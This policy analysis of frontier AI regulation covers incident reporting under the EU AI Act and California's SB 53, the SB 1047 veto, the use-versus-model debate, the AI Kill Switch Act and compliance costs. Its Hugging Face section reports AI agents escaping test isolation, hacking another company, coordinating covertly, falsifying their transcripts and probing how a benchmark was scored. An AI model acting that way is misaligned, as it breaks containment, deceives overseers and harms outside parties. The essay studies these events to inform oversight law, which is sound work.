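LawAI wants the Commission to confirm that attacks by models count and to say whether companies must report near misses. It also wants the duty to cover unreleased models whose actions have substantial effects in the EU, though it doubts that the present Act covers them. It suggests rewarding companies that report, much as aviation protects people from sanctions when they report safety problems. This could encourage companies to report borderline cases, which they can currently keep quiet about with little risk of being found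 out.

### California's SB 53

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a framework describing how they manage catastrophic risks. They can be fined up to $1 million for each violation, according to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026).

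According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, the bill set no standards for the frameworks developers publish and only required them to explain whether and how they manage these risks. The state therefore learns from a framework what a company has promised. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), a critique from the advocacy group ARI, pointed out that the law has no systematic way of checking whether the company keeps its promises. ARI expected enforcement to depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The promises still have some value, because a company that breaks one can now be fined.

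Incident reports should tell the state more. Legislators wrote in their findings, which appear in ETO AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), that timely reports were essential for informing public authorities of emerging risks. But the law's definition of a critical safety incident covers only four situations:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, or steals or alters them, and this leads to death or injury,
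- the developer loses control of a model, and this leads to death or injury,
- a catastrophic risk materialises, which means at least 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage,
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

The first three require serious harm to have already happened. The fourth depends on a judgment that LawAI believes no developer can make with confidence.

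The Hugging Face attack was the first major test of the definition. State officials said it did not meet the reporting threshold, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Some of the agents had falsified their own transcripts, which looks close to the fourth situation. If that did not qualify, it is hard to see what would, short of injuries or enormous damage. The same reasoning would probably exclude the RubyGems incident.

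SB 53's compute threshold may create another exemption, because the law requires incident reports only for models above it. LawAI found no public data showing whether OpenAI's internal model was above the threshold. A developer could therefore have a model capable of breaking into other companies and not have to report incidents involving it to the state. LawAI proposes requiring frontier developers to report incidents involving any of their foundation models.

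Even when an incident qualifies, the developer reports only the date, the reason it qualifies, whether it involved internal use, and a short description. SB 53 gives the Office of Emergency Services no power to require a technical investigation or a follow-up. Early in 2026 the office had not yet released its official reporting system and was giving out contact details in the meantime, according to Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence*.

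The summaries of internal use may be the most informative documents the state receives, because they concern models that nobody outside the company can examine. The office could have received three rounds of them by mid-November 2026. But the developer summarises only the assessments it chooses to do, and LawAI notes that it can therefore limit what the state learns by doing fewer assessments.

Outsiders cannot tell what either duty has produced. Section 22757.13 of the state's Business and Professions Code, reproduced by Counsel Stack, exempts incident reports and internal-use summaries from public-records law. CalMatters (2025) reported that officials can share incident reports with the governor and the legislature, possibly with parts removed. The public will get only anonymised summaries of the incident reports, starting in 2027, according to Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works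 by staying narrow*. The lack of published results in 2026 therefore follows from the law's design and does not show that the office has received nothing.

Supporters of SB 53 see the information it produces as its main purpose. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, November 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes a dilemma for legislators, who may lock in rules that do not work if they act too early but leave people exposed to serious risks if they wait. SB 53 is meant to ease this dilemma by providing evidence for later laws, with companies designing their own safety practices and the state verifying their claims. One of the report's writers has since joined Anthropic, and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI.

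Singer, Ziosi and colleagues argue that early choices will shape how California manages these risks for years. The state still has to decide which companies the law should cover, how detailed their frameworks must be, and how staff should sort incident reports by urgency. The report also concludes that California needs to ensure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. A publicised attack that fell outside the reporting rules strongly supports this recommendation.

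John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, also considers mandatory transparency the right place to start. He argues in AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) that detailed rules cannot keep pace with the technology. The Reason Foundation, a libertarian group, praises SB 53 for choosing disclosure over technical requirements and approval before release, because disclosure leaves room for experiment and lets legislators respond to demonstrated risks. This is a reasonable argument for limiting what the state can forbid, but it gives much less support to a narrow definition of incidents, since legislators cannot respond to demonstrated risks if companies do not have to report them.

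### Illinois and South Korea

Illinois has a similar law, SB 315, which also requires independent audits from 2028. These audits could show whether a developer follows its own framework, which California does not routinely check, but none have taken place yet.

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026, and the government set a threshold of 10^26 operations, along with other conditions. Developers whose models meet these criteria must identify and reduce risks, maintain a system for responding to safety incidents and send the results to the science ministry. The government said it would not impose fines for at least a year. It is too soon to say whether the ministry will learn anything new from these filings.

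### What officials learned by asking

California investigators appear to have learned more by questioning OpenAI than the public learned from its disclosures. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation in September 2026 and then served a subpoena, as Duball reported on 2 October in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. Bonta sued the company on 16 November. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, the complaint says that OpenAI had publicly reported 27 incidents in which it lost control of its agents but had told investigators of more than 80.

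No court has tested the figures, but if they are right, the public did not know about more than 50 of the incidents. The larger number counts losses of control, many of which may have harmed nobody. OpenAI may also have described some of the 53 or more incidents in its confidential summaries to the Office of Emergency Services. According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, OpenAI replied that the suit appeared to single it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. The suit is based on public nuisance and the state's Unfair Competition Law, and California could have used both without SB 53.

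The European Commission has also had to ask companies for information, and its AI Office sent its first formal requests in late August 2026, weeks after the Commission's enforcement powers began. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of requests. The first went to leading developers and covered safety, security, outside evaluations and how they monitor models after release. The second went to more than 30 companies that had neither published the required summaries of their training data nor joined informal talks with the office. The Commission can fine companies for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers, and it can evaluate a model itself if the answers are not enough.

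The second set shows an advantage of making companies publish information. Anyone can see that a training-data summary is missing from a company's website, so the AI Office could find the 30 companies without help. But officials will usually discover a missing incident report only when someone else describes the incident.

On 6 November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about how many incidents had occurred, which models were involved and which incidents took place in Europe. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told reporters that the companies had filed incident reports but that the Commission still had no overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). Her account is probably the most useful public evidence on the EU's reporting duty, because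 she had seen the reports and had little reason to play down their contents. It suggests that the duty alerts officials to individual incidents but does not yet let them judge how common they are.

Virkkunen added that the companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing. Governor Newsom similarly wrote in September, in California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), that some agents had worked undetected for months to hack other companies. A developer cannot report an attack it has not noticed, however broad the definition of an incident or short the deadline. LawAI therefore wants a wider definition to come with a duty to maintain reasonable procedures for detecting incidents.

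Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reported that OpenAI wants SB 53 to require developers to monitor models in training and evaluation for conduct that could breach another company's security. Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend a definition of critical safety incidents that covers loss of control, including the recent hacks. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) noted that some of the order's measures came from SB 1047, which he had vetoed.

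The agencies' recommendations followed on 18 November. They include wider incident reporting, independent testing throughout training and deployment, and a state power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The first two would give officials more information and a way to check it. The shutdown power would go well beyond reporting, and officials could use it sensibly only if they learned of a dangerous model in time.

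## The claim that harm comes from uses and not from models

Registration and reporting duties fall on the companies that build models. The industry was already arguing against regulation at that stage before ChatGPT was released. Yann LeCun, then Facebook's top AI executive, told AFP in July 2021 that he was "generally in favour of regulating a particular application rather than a technology", according to The Star's *Facebook AI guru says regulate its use, not the tech* (2021).

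IBM took the argument to Congress two years later under the name "precision regulation". Montgomery (2023), in *Testimony of Christina Montgomery*, compared AI to a wrench. A worker can use the same wrench to assemble a desk or an airplane, and the rules for each product depend on how people use it. She called it "a serious error" to regulate generative AI apart from its applications. In a later article for The Hill, she added that a new AI agency would know nothing about railways, for example, which the Federal Railroad Administration already understands.

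France, Germany and Italy (2023) made the same case in a paper that November, while negotiators were settling the final text of the EU's AI Act. They wrote that the danger comes from how people apply AI and not from the underlying technology. They wanted codes of conduct for foundation models and, according to Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI*, no sanctions at first. The final Act still put binding duties on the developers of these models.

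In the United States, the argument was most prominent in 2024, during the debate over California's SB 1047. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) reported that Google, Meta, OpenAI and several trade associations opposed the bill because it regulated how companies develop models rather than the harms caused by their use. According to The Nation (2024), LeCun, by then at Meta, asked whether the bill would end California's technology industry. Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher who runs Answer.AI, sent legislators a submission titled *SB-1047 will stifle open-source AI and decrease safety* (2024). After Governor Newsom vetoed the bill, Matt Perault of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz applied the same argument to the next round of state bills in *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development* (2025).

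Most of these people work for companies that build, sell or invest in AI, which is a reason to check the argument carefully but not a reason to reject it. They also disagree about what the law should still ask of developers:

| Who | Comparison | What they would still ask of model developers |
|---|---|---|
| Montgomery | A wrench | Disclosure of technical information about a model's development, performance and training data |
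| France, Germany and Italy | None | Codes of conduct |
| Andrew Ng | An electric motor | More transparency from companies with many users |
| Howard | Pen and paper, a word processor | Rules on any powerful system they run, including inside the company |
| Perault | A hammer | Obedience to the laws that already apply to everyone |

Montgomery is requesting a rule that applies to models, and it would give the public more technical detail than New York's register gives the state. Those who favor regulating applications instead share an argument with three premises: a model harms no one until somebody uses it, its developer cannot foresee or control the uses, and the law already punishes people who do harm.

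### A model harms no one until somebody uses it

Howard (2024), in *What policy makers need to know about AI*, prints the first ten weights of Meta's Llama 3 70B, which are numbers such as 0.0005 and -0.0016, and points out that they cannot do anything by themselves. Running the model only turns one list of numbers into another. Harm becomes possible when someone connects those lists to something outside the model, such as a chatbot or a program for directing police patrols.

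In *Written Statement of Andrew Ng*, Ng argues that a model's size does not reveal how dangerous it is. He compares a 100-horsepower motor, which suits an electric car, with a 2-horsepower motor, which suits a blender. Either could run machinery in a laboratory that makes biological weapons. He accepts that the bigger motor can do more damage but thinks the application matters more. Similarly, small and large models can both give bad medical advice.

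Safety engineers have traditionally assessed systems for particular uses. They assess a self-driving car, for example, for particular roads, speed limits and weather. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, call this "downstream" safety. They contrast it with the "upstream" questions that researchers ask about frontier models regardless of application, such as whether a model could evade human control or explain how to make a bomb.

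Models cause harm only through their use, but this doesn't show that regulation should cover only uses. A vaccine in a warehouse harms no one, and the law still requires approval before a company sells it. Whether to regulate before use depends on how bad the harm could be and how much time anyone would have to stop it once use begins. Officials can wait and correct a faulty product if its harms are small and visible, but not if the first serious misuse kills thousands of people.

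The scope of a rule on use also depends on when use begins, because developers run their models throughout training and testing. Howard writes that a company that connects a model to outside systems during training has already deployed it, and he would regulate such internal deployment like any other. Ng draws the line later, describing a system that a company is testing in its data centre, and that no end user can reach, as technology and not yet an application. A rule on use would therefore cover a company's own experiments under Howard's definition, but under Ng's it would not apply until the company had a product.

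### The developer cannot foresee or control the uses

In a 2024 Time article, Ng wrote that an AI provider cannot determine what customers will do with its technology or guarantee that none of them will misuse it. Howard says the same of web browsers and calculators. He adds that anyone who has a model's weights can quickly change its behaviour. Answers from the Chinese model Qwen 2 72B described Taiwan as an inseparable part of China. After other developers fine-tuned the model for about 0.03% of its original training time, its answers described Taiwan as a sovereign state whose status is in dispute.

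The most careful version of this claim is *AI safety is not a model property*, which Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published in their newsletter in March 2024. Its main example is a phishing email, which tricks the recipient into opening something harmful. Someone might ask an AI assistant to write to a named employee about an urgent project deadline and ask her to open an attachment. The email contains no malicious text, and the assistant never sees the dangerous attachment, so it could reliably refuse to write phishing emails only by refusing to write emails at all.

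Narayanan and Kapoor find the same pattern in other cases. Someone trying to make a pathogen would mostly ask questions about ordinary laboratory biology, so preventing a model from ever helping them would require it to refuse all bioengineers. Someone spreading disinformation could ask for accurate summaries of real news stories and add the misleading context afterwards. Narayanan and Kapoor cite social media research finding that true but misleading content increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times more than false content did.

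They conclude that nobody can say whether a model is safe without specifying where and how people will use it. Most defences against misuse therefore have to be outside the model. Email scanners and lists of dangerous web addresses, for example, block phishing whether a person or a machine wrote the message. They want testers to look for early warning of what attackers will soon be able to do, rather than ask whether someone could misuse a model, since someone always could. They also want outsiders to lead this testing, because a developer that discovers a dangerous ability it cannot remove would have to admit to releasing it.

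In *Blenders Versus Bombs* (2024), Ng relied on the essay when he wrote that safety is a property of applications. But the essay's claim is narrower than his, and mainly concerns misuse. The essay says its argument applies "less strongly" to accidents and to reward hacking, in which a system finds an unintended way to score well on its task. It also lists exceptions within misuse, such as sexual images of children, which a model should refuse to produce in any context.

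The essay also shows only that the model lacks context, and the company that runs the model may have plenty. One polite reminder about a deadline looks like office work, but 4,000 of them sent from one account in an evening, each to a stranger at a different firm, do not. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say that catching misuse afterwards is far easier than building safety into the model, because an analyst who reviews an account can look at hundreds of requests together, and sometimes at the attack that followed. Opponents of developer rules often cite the essay, but it ends by recommending one. It suggests that anyone who hosts a model, open or closed, should have to meet standards for monitoring and reporting misuse.

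The best objection to this premise is that some safeguards are available only to the developer. Cullen (2024) argued in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, a reply to the essay, that some measures make sense at the level of the model and others at the level of the finished system, and that blanket statements in either direction do not help. A hospital or bank that buys access to a model cannot choose its training data, guard its weights before release, or watch what the unfinished model does in the developer's data centre.

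Ng's point about guarantees is a good answer to a law that demands one. He read SB 1047 that way, because a developer could have become liable if someone used its model to cause, for example, $500 million in damage. Marcus, in *The misguided backlash against California's SB-1047*, replied that makers of cars, airplanes and medicines already face such lawsuits. The law can require reasonable precautions, such as working brakes, without requiring a carmaker to foresee every journey. Bengio (2024), in *California's AI safety bill will protect consumers*, described the bill's demands as modest, since developers would have had to assess their own risks and run basic safety tests.

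### Existing law already punishes harmful conduct

Perault argues that the law contains no exception for AI. Fraud is illegal whether the culprit writes the letters by hand or has a model write them, and murder is illegal whatever the weapon. American governments already have laws on deceptive trade practices, civil rights and antitrust. He thinks they may need to train prosecutors and help agencies share information, but he thinks none of this requires new rules on model-building. He also cites the history of the internet, where Congress put no regulatory burden on the protocols that carry web pages and email, and the law dealt with the people who used them to do wrong.

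This premise is strongest for familiar offences by people the police can find, and weaker for new kinds of harm. The examples of good regulation that Ng gave in Time included a Senate bill against sexual deepfakes and new federal guidance on fake product reviews. Both concerned uses, as his argument requires, but lawmakers and officials evidently thought the existing rules were not enough.

Punishment also deters poorly when the damage could exceed what the company can pay. Suppose a developer could pay at most $50 billion before going bankrupt, and an accident with its model would cost society $500 billion. A precaution would cut the yearly chance of the accident from 0.2% to 0.1%. On average, the precaution would save society $500 million a year (0.1% of $500 billion) but save the company only $50 million in damages (0.1% of $50 billion). If the precaution costs $100 million a year, a company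 that considers only its own liability will not buy it, even though it saves society five times that amount. A rule that requires the precaution in advance solves this problem, provided officials know which precaution to require.

Deterrence fails when the offender is anonymous, lives under a government that will not cooperate, or does not expect to survive. In such cases the law can still reach someone else, often the developer. Criminal law is also harder to apply when nobody intended the harm. Civil courts can order compensation without proof of intent, but only after the damage has occurred.

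### Sorting uses by risk

Supporters of use-based regulation want dangerous applications to be regulated. John deVadoss, writing in IEEE Spectrum in February 2026, proposed five tiers of risk for uses of AI. Montgomery and Ng had already described how such a scale could work. Montgomery contrasted a chatbot that recommends restaurants with a system that helps decide who gets credit, housing or a job. She wanted the law to define high-risk uses clearly. Companies in those areas would have to assess the effects of their systems and test them for bias, and the organisations using the systems would have to keep testing them.

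Ng would also consider reach. A chatbot with 100 million users can do more damage than a research project with 100 users, and the company behind it can more easily afford lawyers and auditors. The two criteria sometimes conflict. A diagnostic tool in one small clinic has little reach but can kill a patient, while a homework assistant with millions of users makes mostly trivial mistakes. A regulator would need to decide how to weigh the criteria, but this problem is common in safety regulation and isn't a reason to abandon tiers.

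General-purpose products are much harder to assign to a tier. A person may ask the same chatbot to improve a cover letter, check the dose of a drug and repair code on a company's server. If the tier depends on the use, the provider has to classify each conversation as it happens. If the whole product goes into the highest tier that any conversation might reach, the rule covers nearly everything the model does and begins to resemble a rule on the model. The Center for AI Policy's *Broadening AI Regulation Beyond Use Case* makes the related objection that rules for separate uses do not address misuse across many uses at once or systems that evade control. It favours a central regulator and duties that increase with a model's capabilities.

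Regulating each use separately can also duplicate work. If 500 products share one model with a dangerous flaw, each deployer may have to find the flaw, and none can correct the weights. They could ask the developer for its test results, but a small firm has little bargaining power with a large laboratory. Montgomery's proposal for compulsory disclosure would help here.

### A hiring tool built on a small model

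Suppose a recruitment firm trains a model to rank job applicants. The model has 100 million parameters, and the firm trains it on 10 billion tokens of CVs and job advertisements. The formula for training compute gives 6 × 10^18 operations, about 17 million times below the American threshold for frontier models. The model recommends 30 of every 100 men for interview, but only 18 of every 100 equally qualified women.

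Registration and reporting would not help these women. No plausible compute threshold would cover the model, and a threshold low enough to do so would also cover much harmless software. A rule on hiring tools would apply to models of any size. An inspector could compare the interview rates in the firm's records without knowing how the model works, and could order the firm to correct or withdraw the tool.

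Small and simple systems have done serious harm. Howard points to Australia's Robodebt scheme, which wrongly cut thousands of people off from social services. A background paper for the California State Assembly described the harms of automated decisions as concrete and common, and the risks of frontier models as speculative and remote for now, though possibly catastrophic.

The use is also known in advance, because the firm built the tool to do one job, so the industry argument is right in this case. *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* (2025) separates models built for specific tasks from those that generate content, and argues that regulators should look at the whole chain of risk in a use case, not only the software. For hiring, that would include who reads the ranking, whether anyone can overrule it, and how a rejected applicant can complain.

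### Fraud with an open-weight model

Suppose a criminal downloads an open-weight model, removes its safeguards and runs it on a rented computer. The model writes thousands of personal messages that persuade people to send money to a false account. The fraud is already a crime, as Perault says, and prosecutors need no new law on models to charge it. But the police may never identify the culprit, or may trace him to a country that will not hand him over.

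A register of developers would not help much either. Officials might learn from it who made the model, which they could usually find on the download page, but not who copied it. The developer cannot close a user's account or search logs of what the user did. The AI Alliance, a group that promotes open AI development, made a similar point in *A statement in opposition to California SB 1047*. It objected to the bill's requirement that developers be able to shut down a model and everything derived from it, because a developer no longer controls an open model once a third party has downloaded it. Safety training does not solve the problem because, as Ng notes, there was no known defence against fine-tuning that removes it.

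The most useful measures are those Narayanan and Kapoor recommend, which apply where the fraud has to pass through someone else's system. Email providers can block the messages and banks can delay suspicious payments, whatever model the criminal used. The company that rented him the computer might also notice the abuse. None of these measures requires the government to know how the model was trained.

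A duty on the developer could make a large difference only before it publishes the weights. Whether such a duty is worthwhile depends on what the model would add to the tools criminals already have, which Narayanan and Kapoor call marginal risk. In 2024 they judged that open models added little to the risk from automated searches for software flaws, but substantially to the risk from sexual images made without consent. The judgment on software flaws is now out of date for the strongest models, since Anthropic and OpenAI restricted access to their best hacking models in spring 2026. The case for checking models before release is weak for ordinary fraud letters, which people wrote successfully long before AI, but considerably stronger for a model that could break into a bank's network by itself.

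### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could carry out cyberattacks. The models ran with reduced safeguards, as agents that could take many steps towards a goal by themselves. OpenAI had tried to isolate them from the internet, but they got around the isolation, compromised parts of the company's research systems and then entered Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the incident mainly to a very capable research model, comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, that the company used only internally.

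The attack took place between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed a breach on 16 July. OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents had probably caused the breach, and published its first account the next day (OpenAI, 2026).

OpenAI asked two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to study what the agents had done. METR's August 2026 report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. The study covered only 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), so it provides little evidence of how the behaviour had developed.

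That history matters for regulation because there were warning signs before the intrusion. CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* reported that the behaviour had emerged in OpenAI's research environment more than two months earlier. OpenAI concluded that its attempts to align the models with their assigned tasks had failed as badly as its security. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and leaving their test environments.

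In late July, Fortune (2026) reported that the agents had been searching Hugging Face's data for answers to help them pass a hacking benchmark. METR later concluded that they had mainly been trying to work out how the test was scored. On either account, the agents were pursuing a good test result by means their developer had not intended, and no customer had misused a product. This is close to reward hacking, where Narayanan and Kapoor say their argument is weaker.

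The case is hard to reconcile with each premise of the industry argument. The model did harm before anyone outside the company could use it. OpenAI was both the developer and the user, so it could not blame an unforeseeable customer, and only it could have stopped the tests. Existing law would be difficult to apply if a prosecutor had to prove that a person meant to enter Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI said the models had shown no malicious intent, and a Hugging Face employee told Fortune that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". California did sue under existing law in November, but that was four months later, the company was easy to find, and the attack had killed no one.

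The incident also weakens an estimate that Ng gave the Senate in 2023. Using hypothetical numbers to show how to reason about extinction, he put the chance that a leading AI system would adopt a goal involving the end of humanity at under 0.1% over a century. He multiplied this by two further chances of 1% each to get one in ten million. The Hugging Face agents had no such goal, but Ng supported the first number by saying that advanced systems already understood that people want them to obey the law. The agents may have understood this too when they broke into another company in July 2026.

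Rules on applications would have had little to attach to before the intrusion. Those on developers did somewhat better, though not well:

| Rule | Position before the intrusion |
|---|---|
| Rules on hiring, credit or medical AI | No application in these fields existed |
| Laws on hacking, nuisance and unfair competition | Applied to everyone, but gave officials no information in advance |
| California's duty to publish and follow a safety framework | In force for large frontier developers |
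| California's summaries of risk from internal use | In force, but limited to the assessments that the company chose to make |
| California's and the EU's duties to report incidents | In force, but designed for events that have already happened |
| The federal testing framework of June 2026 | Voluntary |
| New York's RAISE Act | Not in force until January 2027 |

California's summaries were the only way a government could have learned about the danger from an unreleased model while there was still time to ask questions. If OpenAI had recognised and assessed the warning signs, it might have mentioned them in a summary. The company might also have sent the state a confident account of isolation that did not work. The case is therefore strong evidence against rules that apply only once a product exists, and weaker evidence for the developer rules that California had in force.

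A rule on use could cover such a case if lawmakers adopted Howard's definition. He would regulate any deployed system whose models together exceed a compute threshold, including systems that a company runs only for itself. Such a rule might require anyone who runs a powerful agent to contain it, monitor it during tests and report an escape even if nobody is hurt. These duties would fall mainly on the large developers and would resemble those OpenAI later asked California to adopt. Under this definition, much of the disagreement over whether to regulate models or uses disappears.

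### The AI Kill Switch Act

Members of Congress had drafted a bill on loss of control, the AI Kill Switch Act, before the public learned of OpenAI's part in the attack, so they had not written it in response to that news. The draft is stamped 13 July 2026, eight days before OpenAI's disclosure. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran introduce bill to require kill switch* (2026) records that Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the bill on 23 July, two days after the disclosure. Politico's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) linked the two events.

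The bill would require large AI companies to be able to slow, suspend or shut down their most powerful systems, and to report a "covered incident" to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days. The department could then order a proportionate response, up to a shutdown. Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026) gives the maximum penalties as $2 million a day for breaking the general requirements and $20 million a day for defying an order. Lieu defended the plan by saying that "emergencies are the wrong time to invent procedure", which is a good answer to people who would rely on punishment afterwards.

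The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) defines an incident much more broadly than California does in one respect. An incident can be a system sabotaging a shutdown, hiding its actions from a monitor, or pursuing a goal that nobody intended, even if no one is injured. Other unintended conduct counts only if it causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage.

Even so, the bill might not have covered the Hugging Face intrusion. It applies to a company that makes the technology in question available to third parties and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. OpenAI did not offer the research model that mainly drove the attack to anyone. GPT-5.6 Sol, which also took part, went on sale on 9 July and so had earned nothing the year before. To apply the bill, the government would have to argue that "such technology" means the company's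 AI systems in general rather than the particular model.

The bill also excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". OpenAI's agents escaped during a cybersecurity evaluation. The government could argue that the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and that the environment was no longer controlled once the agents had left it. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", so a company could claim that an evaluation was still a structured test after it went wrong.

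Both limits have sensible purposes. Lawmakers do not want to burden a company that sells nothing, and they want testers to provoke dangerous behaviour without having to report to the government each time they succeed. The bill could keep the testing exemption but still cover any test in which a system reaches computers its operator does not control. The department would have to revise the definitions of covered companies and technology each year, and could use those revisions to include models that developers use only internally. It would have no similar power to change the definition of an incident, so Congress would have to narrow the testing exemption.

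## The claims about small developers, copying and free speech

Opponents of rules on model developers also raise three objections that do not depend on the argument for regulating uses. They argue that compliance costs weigh most on start-ups, that a national law cannot reach copied weights or foreign laboratories, and that the US Constitution protects the publication of code. The first two came up repeatedly in the debate over California's SB 1047, the bill on large models that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024.

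### SB 1047 and its veto

State Senator Scott Wiener's bill passed both houses in the last days of August 2024. The text in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million of computing to train. It also covered models that someone made from a covered model by fine-tuning it with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost above $10 million. Developers would have had these duties:

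- **Before training:** protect the model from theft, be able to shut down every copy under their control, and write and publish a safety protocol.
- **Before release:** test whether the model could cause or materially enable a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon, and keep records that would let outsiders repeat the tests.
- **Afterwards:** hire an outside auditor every year, send the attorney general a signed statement of compliance, and report safety incidents within 72 hours.

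A developer could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Companies that rented out large computing clusters would have had to identify customers who used enough computing power to train a covered model. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could have reached 10% of the cost of the training compute, or 30% for a repeat violation. For a model whose training compute cost $100 million, the maximum penalties would have been $10 million and $30 million.

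In its letter of opposition, OpenAI (2024) argued that weapons risks are a national security matter for federal agencies, and that the bill would drive engineers out of California. Wiener replied that the company had not criticised "a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). He was nearly right, although OpenAI did object to California enforcing safety protocols. It did not argue that writing or following one would be too expensive.

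On the same day, Anthropic (2024) told Newsom that the amended bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though it was not certain. It thought companies like itself could manage the burden and that the thresholds largely exempted smaller ones. It still worried that the attorney general could ask a court to act against a developer before any harm had occurred. It also found the audit rules ambiguous, since auditors would have to measure compliance with language about "reasonable care".

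Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September, and his stated reasons were nearly the opposite of the companies' argument that it would burden start-ups. Newsom (2024) wrote that by covering only the largest and most expensive models, the bill could give the public a "false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting and would have applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large model. He rejected OpenAI's main argument, writing that a California-only approach "may well be warranted" if Congress did not act.

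The successor, SB 53, which Anthropic endorsed, is much lighter. According to the law firm ZwillGen, legislators left out the procedures before training, the yearly audits, the shutdown capability and the penalties based on computing costs, among other things. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that SB 53 also puts duties only on developers, whereas SB 1047 had covered cloud companies and auditors too.

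### What compliance costs

There appears to be no published estimate of what SB 53 or New York's RAISE Act costs a developer. The closest figures come from other rules.

*EU AI Act Compliance Analysis*, published by the non-profit group The Future Society in December 2023, estimated the cost of complying with the European Parliament's draft duties for general-purpose models, the strictest version then under negotiation. It assumed that a developer would need five extra staff for at least three months to test each model, plus an outside evaluation, technical documentation and a quality management system. It compared the compliance cost with a company's total investment in building a model, including buying chips and a year's salaries. The last column of the table below instead compares the compliance cost with the cost of renting chips for the final training run, using Heim and Koessler's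 2024 figures, extended downwards to 10^24, and treating one euro as one dollar.

| Training compute | Compliance cost per model | Share of total investment | Share of chip rental |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | €0.82 million | 1.34% | About 118% |
| 10^25 | €0.98 million | 0.42% | About 14% |
| 10^26 | €1.41 million | 0.07% | About 2% |

The Future Society called the costs negligible and used them to argue for stricter rules. The costs are negligible for a company that owns its chips and trains at the frontier. But the table also supports the critics, because a hundredfold increase in training compute less than doubles the compliance cost. A start-up that rents chips for a run of 10^24 operations could spend more on compliance than on the run. The estimate is old, and the final AI Act differs from the draft, so the ratios are more useful than the amounts.

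*Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) cites higher estimates of the cost of complying with the AI Act, of up to €400,000 or an additional 17% in development costs. The Act covers AI applications as well as models, and people can easily use a figure for one in an argument about the other. The Future Society, for example, took its figures for documentation and quality management from an official estimate for high-risk applications.

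The best American comparison is in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (Rinehart 2025), published by the American Enterprise Institute. It compares the Commerce Department's 2024 proposal for quarterly reports on large training runs with California's draft rules on automated decisions. The department expected its proposal to take 5,000 hours a year across at most 15 companies, but three trade bodies said that this significantly underestimated the work. California's rules would make businesses notify people and let them opt out when software helps decide things like jobs, loans or housing.

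| | Federal reports on large models | California's draft rules on automated decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Businesses covered | 0 to 15 | 13,082 to 52,326 |
| Hours for each | 333, if there are 15 | 240 to 360 in the first year |
| Cost for each | About $33,500, at the $101 an hour California assumed for lawyers | $21,874 to $32,810 in the first year |
| Total | About $500,000 a year | $835 million in the first year |

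The cost per business is almost the same, but the rule on uses covers thousands of times as many businesses. The federal number may well be too low. Rinehart asked three chatbots to estimate the hours, a weak method, and the highest estimate was 1,140 per company. Even that would bring the total to only about $1.7 million. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues more generally that relying too heavily on advance risk assessments by deployers would spread the burden across the whole economy.

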